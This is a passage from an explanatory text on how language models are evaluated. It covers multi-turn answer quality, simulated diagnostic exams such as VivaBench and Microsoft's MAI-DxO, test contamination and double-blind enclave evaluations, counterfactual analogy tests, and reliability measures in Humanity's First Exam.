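Follow-ups also make the conversation longer, and this alone can lower the quality of an answer. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by asking each model the same question twice, once on its own and once at the end of a conversation of up to eight questions on related topics. The model never needed the earlier conversation to answer the final question. GPT-4.1 then judged which answer was better.

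If the conversation made no difference, the later answer would win half the time. It won 40 per cent of the comparisons for GPT-5 Chat, 48 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 34 per cent for the open model Olmo 3.1 32B. For Qwen 3 8B it won 53 per cent, so some models may benefit from the earlier turns. GPT-5.2's result suggests the effect can be small in a strong model.

These figures measure which answer a judge preferred, and a less polished answer may still be correct. Graf and colleagues also gave every candidate the same conversation history, with earlier replies written by an older GPT-4 model. A real oral exam could be harder, since the candidate's own early mistakes stay in the conversation and it may build on them. The loss also depends on training. When the researchers trained an early version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 additional conversations, its later answers won 43 per cent of the comparisons,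 up from 30 per cent.

An examiner can check for this effect by starting a new conversation and asking the failed follow-up question again, with any facts it needs from the earlier conversation. If the model now answers correctly, the failure is evidence about how it handles long conversations, but little evidence about its knowledge of the subject. The failure still matters to a user who plans to consult the model for an hour at a time.

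## Case examinations in which the candidate must ask for the facts

In most oral exams the examiner asks the questions and so decides which facts matter, but medical schools also use exams in which the candidate does most of the asking. The examiner describes a patient in a sentence or two, for example a 60-year-old man with chest pain, and reveals further facts only if the candidate asks for them. The candidate asks about the patient's history, requests examination findings, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis.

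A written vignette about the same man would state that the pain spreads to his left arm, that he is sweating and that his heart tracing is abnormal. The candidate would only have to recognise a heart attack. The vignette's writer has already picked those facts out of the hundreds a doctor could have asked about, so a high score on vignettes doesn't show that a model would find such facts itself or know when to stop asking.

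### How VivaBench works

Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built such an exam for models and called it VivaBench. The version that Chiu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference has 1,762 cases, which physicians curated. The detailed results below come from a version with 990 cases, all based on published case reports. Each exam has two phases:

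1. The model reads a short description of the patient, then asks questions and requests physical findings in its own words. A program looks up the matching facts in the case and returns only those. If the patient does not have a symptom the model asks about, the program says so.
2. The model gives a provisional list of diagnoses, with its confidence in each. It then orders laboratory tests and scans, and ends with a final list.

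The diagnosis counts as exactly right if it has the same code as the true one in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's catalogue of diseases. A separate score, between −1 and 1, adds up the model's confidence in right or nearly right diagnoses and subtracts its confidence in wrong ones. A model that puts 70 per cent on the right disease and 30 per cent on a wrong one scores 0.4. Two more figures measure the questioning:

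precision = relevant facts requested ÷ all facts requested

recall = relevant facts requested ÷ all relevant facts in the case

For comparison, each model also diagnosed the same cases with all the facts supplied. The table gives the percentage of cases in which its first choice was exactly right:

| Model | After questions and examination | After tests | All facts supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 35 | 69 |
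| o4-mini | 15 | 32 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 23 | 61 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 10 | 16 | 60 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8 | 23 | 52 |
| Qwen 3 | 10 | 21 | 47 |

Every model did about twice as well or better when it did not have to ask for the facts. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the models have the medical knowledge but struggle to gather the facts they need to apply it.

Part of the gap may come from the exam itself. If a case report does not mention a standard blood test, the program returns a normal value. If a report on a patient with anaemia left out the patient's low iron, for example, a model that sensibly requests an iron test will get a normal result. Memory could also widen the gap, because a full description makes a published case easier to recognise. When Chiu and colleagues asked the models to continue the case reports from their first sentences, no model reproduced the original wording,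 but a model could still remember how a case ended.

A language model sorted the failures by cause, attributing 348 to poor hypotheses, 291 to stopping too soon, 90 to inadequate tests, and 9 to wrong disease codes. In individual transcripts, models fixed on an early guess or failed to check for dangerous conditions such as a heart attack. Some ordered obscure genetic tests. All the models tended to become more confident in the diagnoses they kept, whether or not these were right.

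Doctors make the same mistakes, but the human comparison is too small to show whether doctors or models make more of them. Four clinicians gave provisional diagnoses for 14 cases, and their top three included the correct one 68 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the models. Each model took the exam only once, and all six date from 2025 or earlier.

### How Microsoft built MAI-DxO

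Microsoft's researchers got much higher scores on cases chosen for their difficulty. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 New England Journal of Medicine cases into a test called SDBench and built a system, MAI-DxO, to take it. The journal Science published the study in October 2026 (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026).

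In SDBench, a language model called the Gatekeeper holds the case file. It answers specific requests, but refuses vague ones such as "blood work" and does not interpret results. In early trials it replied "Not Available" when the file lacked a requested test, so candidates could infer that they were on the wrong track. It now invents a result that fits the rest of the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possible problems and agreed that none had given away the diagnosis.

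A second model, the Judge, marks the final diagnosis from 1 to 5. A 4 counts as correct and means the candidate named the right disease but missed a detail that would hardly change the treatment. Microsoft's own physicians disagreed with the Judge on 5 of 112 diagnoses, and thought it was too strict on 4 of those.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and another chooses up to three tests that would best tell them apart. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth suggests cheaper tests that would give the same information, and the last checks that test names are valid and that the reasoning is consistent. After debating, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

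字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese report on the Science paper, describes a patient with repeated falls, weak legs, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 on its own focused on nerve disease, ordered several tests and gave a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, then ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed scurvy.

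### What the diagnoses cost

SDBench charges $300 for each visit to a doctor. Any number of questions in a row counts as one visit, which ends when the candidate orders a test. The researchers matched each test to a standard billing code and took its price from one large American health system's 2023 list. Prices elsewhere would be different, so the totals are useful mainly for comparing candidates with each other. These are the 2025 results:

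| Candidate | Correct (%) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3 | 85.5 | $7,184 |

Most of the accuracy came from o3. A single panel with no budget limit raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, which was not statistically significant, but cut the cost by 40 per cent. Weaker models gained more from the panel, and the average improvement across models was 11 points.

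One patient, in hospital for alcohol withdrawal, had drunk hand sanitiser. On its own, o3 suspected that antibiotics were poisoning him, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a total cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital and asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything. The patient admitted drinking it, a blood test confirmed it, and the total cost was $795.

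o3 alone got 79 per cent on SDBench's hard cases, while the best model on VivaBench got 35 per cent. One likely reason for the gap is that o3 ordered thousands of dollars' worth of tests per case, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro placed orders in only about two turns per case on VivaBench. SDBench's marking also allows small omissions, and its Gatekeeper does not answer "normal" by default. VivaBench's large drop therefore depends partly on the rules of the exam and does not show that language models are generally bad at diagnosing step by step.

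### Which physicians MAI-DxO beat

The physicians in the 2025 version were 21 generalists from the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four in hospitals. They questioned the same Gatekeeper by text chat, with no limit on time or tests, and spent about 12 minutes on each case. They could not consult textbooks or colleagues, or search the internet, where they might have found the published answers.

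The Science paper relaxed one of these limits by letting some physicians use textbooks and search the internet. *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, gives MAI-DxO's accuracy on the journal's cases as 83 per cent. Physicians without reference materials got 22 per cent, and those with them got 36 per cent, still 47 points below MAI-DxO.

According to 박, the American technology site TechCrunch objected that such difficult cases normally go to specialists or teams. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) made the same point. This is a good objection to the claim that MAI-DxO outperforms the best medical care, since nobody gave the cases to a hospital team. It matters less for a patient who can only see a general practitioner. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole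 hospital.

A second set of more typical cases, from American emergency departments, partly answers the objection. MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent on these and physicians scored 47 per cent. The lead shrank from 47 points to 33, so the choice of cases explains only part of the original gap.

Another study found a smaller lead over a broader group of doctors. *堪比内科医生，科学家开发医疗AI模型管理患者* (冯, 2026) describes MIRA, a system from Heidelberg University Hospital that questions a simulated patient and chooses from more than 85,000 possible actions. On more than 500 emergency cases, it diagnosed 87.8 per cent correctly, compared with 78.1 per cent for six physicians from different specialties. The cases and rules differ from Microsoft's, so the leads are not directly comparable, but the result fits TechCrunch's suspicion that the choice of doctors matters.

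Every patient in the New England Journal of Medicine set is ill, usually with an unusual condition. Nori and colleagues point out that they therefore could not measure false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 tired patients have a rare disease. A system that finds 83 per cent of rare diseases will catch about eight of them. If it also wrongly diagnoses a rare disease in 10 per cent of the others, it will produce 99 false alarms, which would not lower its accuracy score on SDBench.

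### One diagnosis, two routes

A candidate can also reach the right diagnosis for a bad reason. Suppose a blood clot in the lung gives a woman sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and her case file contains eight relevant facts.

Candidate A asks for ten facts, seven of which are relevant. The patient's pain is sharper when she breathes in, her leg has been in plaster for three weeks and the calf is swollen. Her pulse is fast and her oxygen is low. A heart tracing shows no heart attack, and a scan shows the clot. Candidate B asks whether the pain is sharper when she breathes in and whether she has any allergies, then guesses that she has a clot.

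| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | right | right |
| Precision | 7 ÷ 10 = 70% | 1 ÷ 2 = 50% |
| Recall | 7 ÷ 8 = 88% | 1 ÷ 8 = 13% |
| Cost, if the two tests cost $1,500 | $1,800 | $300 |

The candidates get the same outcome score. B would even come out ahead on SDBench, because it got the same result for a sixth of the price. But B's recall on VivaBench would be lower, because it missed nearly everything that distinguishes a clot from other causes of the same symptoms.

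The next patient with the same symptoms might have a tear in the main artery from the heart. B would probably guess a clot again, and the anti-clotting drug usually given for a clot could kill her. If half of such patients have a clot, B will be right half the time. Examiners can therefore detect a guesser from accuracy alone, but only over many cases, including some with the same initial symptoms but different diagnoses.

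Process scores can also be unfair. An experienced doctor might suspect the clot from the plaster cast and order the scan at once, which would be sound medicine but would score low on recall. Asking the model to explain its reasoning is not a reliable alternative, because several studies have found that the reasoning a model states can differ from the process that produced its answer (*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, 2026). The model's questions at least record what information it had when it decided.

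Scores based only on the final diagnosis can hide weaknesses earlier in a model's diagnostic work. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues found that models did well at the final diagnosis but worse at listing the other diseases that might explain the symptoms, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). A doctor needs that list early to decide what to ask next.

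### Knowing what to ask outside medicine

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, tested the same skill with 5,251 problems in mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and the game of Twenty Questions. They made most of these by removing a known number of facts from a problem with one answer. Suppose a model is told only that an animal can swim and is a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. It may need to ask whether the animal has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. If the animal has gills, the model can stop after one question, but identifying a turtle takes all three.

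Each problem comes in several versions that begin identically but have different answers, so a candidate like B cannot succeed by always guessing the most likely answer. This precaution matters because Huang and colleagues found that on MediQ, an earlier medical test, a medium-sized model answered 60 to 70 per cent of the cases correctly before asking any questions.

They also score the questioning separately from the answer. "Final sufficiency" records whether the facts the model gathered leave only one possible answer, regardless of the answer it gives. A model that guesses correctly without enough facts therefore fails on sufficiency, and one that gathers enough facts passes even if it then reasons badly and gives a wrong answer.

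In the logic problems, models almost always noticed that something was missing, and wrongly called a problem complete less than 1 per cent of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number about four times as often as they overestimated it. No model identified the right set of missing facts in more than 40 per cent of problems with two missing, or 20 per cent with three. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little. They solved the problems when given the missing facts, so their difficulty was in working out what to ask for.

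When 12 of the 14 models asked their first useful question on the second try, they succeeded almost as often as when they asked one on the first, within five percentage points. When more facts were missing, success depended more on how long the model kept asking, which fits VivaBench's finding that many models stop too soon. In the medical problems, which follow published decision trees, asking in the wrong order also lowered accuracy, even when the model collected every fact.

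Using the answers is a separate skill from asking the questions. In Twenty Questions, several models read the same finished conversation and had to name the object. Some did much better than others.

These results do not mean that models are poor at asking in every field. The models solved the original school mathematics problems so reliably that the researchers had to write harder ones. Newer models have since overtaken those in the main comparison, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. All questions also counted equally, whether they were harmless or called for a painful test, so a model had little reason to stop early.

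### Simulated and real patients

As soon as MAI-DxO asked, the Gatekeeper disclosed that the man had drunk hand sanitiser. A real patient might be ashamed, confused or unable to remember. The Gatekeeper answers from a complete file, in clinical language, so the candidate never has to work out what "I feel funny" means or notice that two answers conflict. Researchers could program a simulated patient to forget or mislead, but they would have to check that it does so the way real people do.

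The candidate also never examines anyone. If it asks whether the abdomen is tender, it receives the finding of a doctor who pressed on the abdomen and judged the patient's reaction. The exam therefore doesn't test this part of a doctor's skill, and the format may put human candidates at a disadvantage, because they normally learn a lot from seeing and touching a patient.

Finally, the candidate's decisions in the simulation affect no real patient. A needless biopsy adds a few hundred or thousand dollars to the bill but causes no pain, delay or infection, and a wrong diagnosis loses one mark. A doctor is responsible for the patient. A doctor can also protect against a mistake by starting treatment, watching the response and changing course, whereas SDBench ends when the candidate names a disease. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes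 that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

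## Tests with unseen, reworded and repeated questions

A test score alone does not show whether a candidate worked out the answers or guessed them. Researchers can reduce this doubt by keeping the model and the tested skill the same, changing one feature of the questions, and checking whether the score changes. If a model has memorized the answers, its score should fall on new questions. If it depends on familiar wording, its score should fall when the questions are reworded. If it is partly guessing, its answers should vary when researchers repeat a question.

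### Leaked answers, practice and web search

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. It often happens by accident, because companies train models on text from the web, where people post and discuss tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies of the problem. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models, and Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that leaks raise scores more in larger models.

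A model may also have practised on thousands of puzzles of the same type without ever seeing the ones in the test. People benefit from practice too. *Retesting in Selection* (Hausknecht et al., 2007) combined 50 studies of people who took ability tests more than once. These people practised far less than a model can, yet their scores rose by an average of 0.26 standard deviations, or about 4 IQ points. The gain was larger when they had coaching or took the identical test again.

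A model with an internet connection can look up an answer during the test, even if the answer was never in its training data.

These explanations predict different results. The table assumes that the new questions are unpublished and as hard as the old ones:

| Source of the score on a public test | New questions of the same type | New type of question | Old questions without internet |
|---|---|---|---|
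| Leaked answers | falls | falls | unchanged |
| Practice on the type | unchanged | falls | unchanged |
| Web search | falls | falls | falls |
| General ability | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

Most real scores probably have several sources, so a fall is usually partial.

Web search is the easiest of these to detect, because an evaluator can switch it off and compare the answers. Phan and colleagues used this comparison to clean up Humanity's Last Exam after its release. They flagged every question that a model answered correctly with search but wrongly without it, then checked them by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. The manual check was necessary because a model can also get a question wrong once and right the next time by chance.

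### A parallel set of school mathematics problems

To detect leaked answers, a test maker needs new questions that match the old ones in difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, by Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI (2024), describes a set of such questions for GSM8K, a public collection of school word problems. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems without help from language models and matched them to the originals in features such as the number of steps. To test the match, the researchers showed people four old problems and one new one and asked them to pick out the new one. People chose correctly about 22 per cent of the time, compared with the 20 per cent expected from random guessing.

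Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while many of the most capable ones showed hardly any drop. Models that could more easily reproduce the text of the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had memorised part of the test.

For a model that solves 90 per cent of both sets, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 1.2 points, so a gap of 2 points is weak evidence of contamination. A gap of 8 points is too large to be chance, so contamination inflated some of these scores. Even so, the affected models kept most of their score on problems they could not have memorised.

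### Who has seen a private test?

A test maker can keep some questions private from the start instead of writing a new set each time. This works only if the model's developer doesn't see them. OpenAI, for example, funded FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics problems, and has exclusive access to part of it, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

Even without such an arrangement, an evaluator who tests a commercial model normally has to send the questions in readable form to the model owner's servers. The owner can promise not to keep them, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. The evaluator can therefore be certain that a private set is unseen only the first time it is used.

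*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a contaminated test to an exam whose questions a student has seen in advance, so that a perfect score means nothing. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot of what it calls double-blind evaluation, which is meant to solve this problem. The company cannot see the questions, and the evaluator cannot see the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its answers).

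The pilot used a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with keys that even the owner of the machine cannot read. An evaluation works like this:

1. One side starts the enclave with software that both sides trust. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of that software, and each side checks it before sending anything.
2. The company sends its model in encrypted form, and the evaluator does the same with the questions.
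3. Each side reviews the other's code, with trade secrets blacked out. The code runs only if both approve it.
4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave. The results go to whichever side the two have agreed on, and the enclave shuts down.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI, an institute that audits AI systems, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model with its own questions. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had tried the method on GPT-2, an old public model, with public data, so neither side had a secret to protect.

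The MLCommons questions came from a reserve that no model had processed. They covered hazards such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and the Singapore questions were meant to draw out harmful content, so neither set measured ability. The technical report contains no scores. The pilot shows that two organisations can test a commercial model this way, but it doesn't show how much leaks inflate scores on ability tests.

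The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Trask and colleagues say that some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so AVERI could not have all of it inspected. The enclave was in Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. Encryption adds less than 5 per cent to the computing, and legal agreements and code review are the slow part.

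### What a private test cannot rule out

A model can be trained for a secret test if the type of question is known. Tracking AI's offline questions, for example, are unpublished, but any company can generate millions of similar puzzles for training. A high score on a private set rules out copied answers, but not heavy training on the same type of question.

Practice is a legitimate way to learn to solve matrix puzzles, so a well-practised model really can solve them. But its score is weak evidence of fluid intelligence, because the puzzles are no longer unfamiliar to it.

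A company can also gain an advantage by entering several versions of a model. Trask and colleagues mention an AI developer that privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and published only the best result. Even if all 27 were equally good and none had seen a question in advance, the luckiest would score about two standard errors above their true level.

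### The dispute over letter analogies

Evaluators can test for the effects of practice by changing the question so that familiar patterns no longer lead to the right answer. The best-known example comes from a dispute about analogies.

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu (2023), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 four kinds of analogy problem. One kind used grids of digits with a missing entry, modelled on the matrix puzzles in IQ tests. Another used strings of letters:

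If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what does *i j k l* change to?

The last letter moves one step along the alphabet, so the answer is *i j k m*. GPT-3 matched or outperformed students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on most of the problems. Webb and colleagues concluded that large language models had acquired a general ability to find analogies without being trained for it.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (2024) suspected that GPT-3 was relying on its familiarity with the alphabet. In *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they gave people and three GPT models the same problems with altered alphabets. In some versions only a few letters had moved, and in others most of them had. Suppose, for example, that *e* and *m* swap places:

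*a b c d m f g h i j k l e n o p …*

In this alphabet, *a b c d* changes to *a b c m*, so *i j k l* should change to *i j k e*. The rule is the same as in the ordinary alphabet, and the prompt gives the new alphabet in full, but the usual answer, *i j k m*, is now wrong.

People solved about three-quarters of the simpler problems across all the alphabets, while the three models solved between about a third and a half. People did almost as well on the altered alphabets as on the normal one, but the models did much worse on the altered ones.

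Webb and colleagues replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the change had added a second task, working out each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to be bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run short programs that could do the counting, it solved the altered problems about as well as people, though it still had to find the rule itself.

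This reply is good, but it does not explain every result. Lewis and Mitchell had checked whether the models could name the next or previous letter in an altered alphabet, and GPT-4 almost always could. In a later paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, they also changed the digit grids. Moving the empty cell away from its usual corner requires no extra counting, yet it hurt the GPT models' performance and hardly affected people's. Replacing the digits with symbols did not have this effect, so the models did not fail on every unfamiliar version.

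Webb's group and Lewis and Mitchell largely agree about the results. GPT-4 could find the rule in many altered problems, but without a tool it could not apply the rule as reliably as a person. Webb's group has the better case if analogical reasoning means only finding the rule, while Lewis and Mitchell have the better case if it also means applying the rule to unfamiliar material without a tool.

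### Newer models on altered analogies

Models that reason at length before answering can write out an unfamiliar alphabet and count along it, which removes much of the difficulty that Webb's group described, but at first they were still not robust to other changes. Camposampiero and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on matrix puzzles written as numbers in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*. When they made the puzzles longer, used a wider range of numbers, added irrelevant details and made some values uncertain, o3-mini's score fell from 86.6 to 17.0 per cent and R1's from 80.6 to 23.2 per cent.

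Guessing among eight options gives 12.5 per cent, so o3-mini was not far above chance. But that comparison changes several features at once and makes the puzzles harder as well as less familiar, so it does not show which change caused the drop, or that practice explained the original score.

Both models are now well over a year old. Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, includes text questions in which a model must manipulate symbols strictly by rule and ignore what they mean, much as it would with an altered alphabet. Kelly and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped far more on text and symbolic questions than on pictures. They had also planned to test analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", but the finished exam contains none, perhaps because the newest models rarely get simple ones wrong or because the exam's writers could not produce enough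 suitable questions.

### Stating a concept and using it

Another way to change a question is to test the same concept with a different task. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill in a missing word in a poem with that scheme, it chose one that did not rhyme, then correctly said that the word did not rhyme.

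Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can catch nearly everyone who has not understood it. If models misunderstand concepts in ways people never do, the same questions may miss their mistakes, and a good score no longer implies understanding.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it also had to recognise examples of it, produce an example, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. The "Potemkin rate" is the rate of failure on these tasks, scaled so that 0 means no mistakes and 1 means doing no better than chance. It was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 for each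 of the other two tasks.

The figure of 0.55 is relative to guessing. Recognising an example is a yes-or-no question, so guessing would get half the answers wrong, and 0.55 of that is about 27 per cent. That is still a high error rate for a model that has just given the correct definition.

The most common objection is that people can also define concepts they fail to use. A student may recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, and then fail to find one in a game. The argument holds only if such gaps are rarer or different in people, but the paper reports no human scores on the same tasks. Using a concept can also require skills that defining it does not. For example, whether two words rhyme depends on how they sound, but a language model works with pieces of written text.

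In a separate test, the models produced an example of a concept and later judged whether the example was correct. GPT-4o often contradicted itself, scoring about 0.6 on the same scale, but the reasoning model o3-mini hardly ever did. Such contradictions are therefore not a fixed feature of language models. Consistency alone does not meet the paper's standard, because a model can be consistently wrong. The results are good evidence that a correct definition is a poor test of whether a model can use the concept, but weaker evidence that models differ from people in this respect.

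### How Humanity's First Exam works

All these experiments change the question. Humanity's First Exam (HFE) also repeats it, to find out whether a model that can answer an easy question does so every time. In one question, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

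Kelly and colleagues started from widely shared social-media posts about silly mistakes by new models. They expanded these into 500 trial questions, identified 23 skills, and wrote new questions for each skill. Every question had to be easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. The finished exam covers 20 of the skills with 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

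The researchers gave every prompt to 18 models six times, without web search or code execution. They published 112 prompts and kept the other 432 private.

Their measures build on pass@k (at least one of k attempts is right) and pass^k (all k are right). If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For a model that is right 97 per cent of the time, with four attempts:

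pass@4 = 1 − 0.03⁴ = 0.9999992

pass^4 = 0.97⁴ = 0.885

The same model therefore looks perfect on one measure and fails more than one time in nine on the other. The gap is wider for weaker models. A model that is right half the time scores 94 per cent on pass@4 but 6 per cent on pass^4.

HFE's main score, family pass^4, is stricter still. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The more lenient family pass@4 measures whether the model can solve a family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

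### How reliable the best models are

The top five models got 96 to 98 per cent of single attempts right and scored 100 per cent on family pass@4, but they averaged only 85.8 per cent on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4 per cent, and Google's own flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, outside the top five, scored 73.7 per cent, and the least reliable model scored 18.6 per cent.

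The average of 85.8 per cent is not comparable with the 88.5 per cent calculated above, because a model must give 16 right answers to pass a family and the calculation covered only four. If attempts were independent, a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would pass only 0.97¹⁶ = 61 per cent of the families. The best models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families.

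GPT-6.2 Astra is almost perfectly reliable on most easy questions but quite unreliable on a few. It was correct on 97.8 per cent of single attempts, so four rounds of all 544 prompts would produce about 48 wrong answers. If these were spread at random, about 30 per cent of the question families would contain at least one. Astra's actual score implies that only 7.6 per cent do, or about ten families, with an average of nearly five mistakes in each.

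Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96 to 98 per cent accuracy can still fail most tasks that have many steps. If mistakes are independent, a model with 97 per cent accuracy on each step will fail most tasks of 23 or more steps. But if mistakes cluster in certain kinds of steps, the kinds of steps a task involves predict failure better than how many it has. A model that is bad at counting objects in pictures might often fail a short task that requires it, but could complete a long task that avoids its weak spots nearly every time.

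### Mistakes in reading pictures

Most of these weak spots involve pictures. Visual mistakes made up 73 per cent of all wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31 per cent and miscounting objects for 23 per cent. Pictures appear in 316 of the 544 prompts, or 58 per cent, so these figures imply that a model was at least about twice as likely to get a picture prompt wrong as a text prompt.

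A model that miscounts the mugs or misreads an IQ puzzle may be failing at vision rather than reasoning, so HFE's overall score could be a poor guide to the reliability of a model that works only with text. Visual mistakes matter as much as any others for a robot or a program that reads screenshots. Longer reasoning also helps less here, perhaps because a model that has misread a picture then reasons from the wrong facts.

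### Questions that models had already failed

HFE's scores do not measure how often models fail on everyday questions, because its makers looked for questions that models get wrong. They tried each candidate question four times on each of five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and discarded it if all 20 answers were correct.

This filter is much weaker than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which rejected most questions that even one model could answer. If all five models had a 97 per cent chance of answering an HFE question correctly, at least one of 20 independent answers would be wrong 46 per cent of the time. Some questions may therefore have been included because of a single chance error. That would help explain how newer models can score 97 per cent on questions chosen because models had failed them.

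The same selection makes it difficult to compare the models with people. At least three of four human raters had to answer each original question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8 per cent, according to Faisal. The best models scored higher. But the raters answered each question only once, so nobody knows how many families a person would complete without a mistake. People also get bored and careless, so they may find it hard to give 16 right answers in a row. HFE shows that the best models are not perfectly reliable on easy questions, but not that they are less reliable than people.

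### What a success and a failure show

A model's successes are better evidence of what it can do than its failures are of what it cannot. If it solves a problem that it cannot have seen and is unlikely to guess, it has the ability to solve that problem, at least under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, but the cause could also be a confusing prompt, a picture it could not read or bad luck. For example, GPT-4 failed many altered analogies on its own but solved them when it could run code, so its earlier failures did not show that it could not find the rule.

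ARC-AGI-3, the set of video games without instructions, is a recent example. A model plays the games through a harness, the software that passes it the game's state, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7 per cent with the organisers' standard harness, which lets a model keep notes of its choice. With OpenAI's own harness it scored 99.9 per cent, according to *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026). Anyone who saw only the lower score might have concluded that the model could not play many of the games efficiently.

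The higher score reflects both the model and the harness. If the harness supplied hints about the games, they would account for part of the score, whereas a harness that only improved the model's memory would mainly have removed an obstacle. The lower score is still fairer for comparing models, since all of them can use the standard harness.

A high pass@4 on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of ability, because a model that guesses at random among five options has a 59 per cent chance of being right at least once in four attempts. Even on tasks where guessing is hopeless, such as writing a long proof, a high pass@4 is of little benefit to a user who cannot tell which of the four attempts is right.

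A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when evaluators have ruled out other explanations. A model with an even chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt would fail ten times in a row only once in 1,024 trials on average. Ten straight failures therefore make bad luck an unlikely explanation, but the cause could still be a bad prompt or an unreadable picture, which would affect every attempt. To rule those out, evaluators have to retest the model after rewording the question, describing the picture in words or supplying a tool.

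For claims about reliability, however, a wrong answer is stronger evidence than a right one. One miscount of the coffee mugs refutes the claim that a model always gets such questions right, while one correct count does little to support it.

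## Whether models' scores share a general factor

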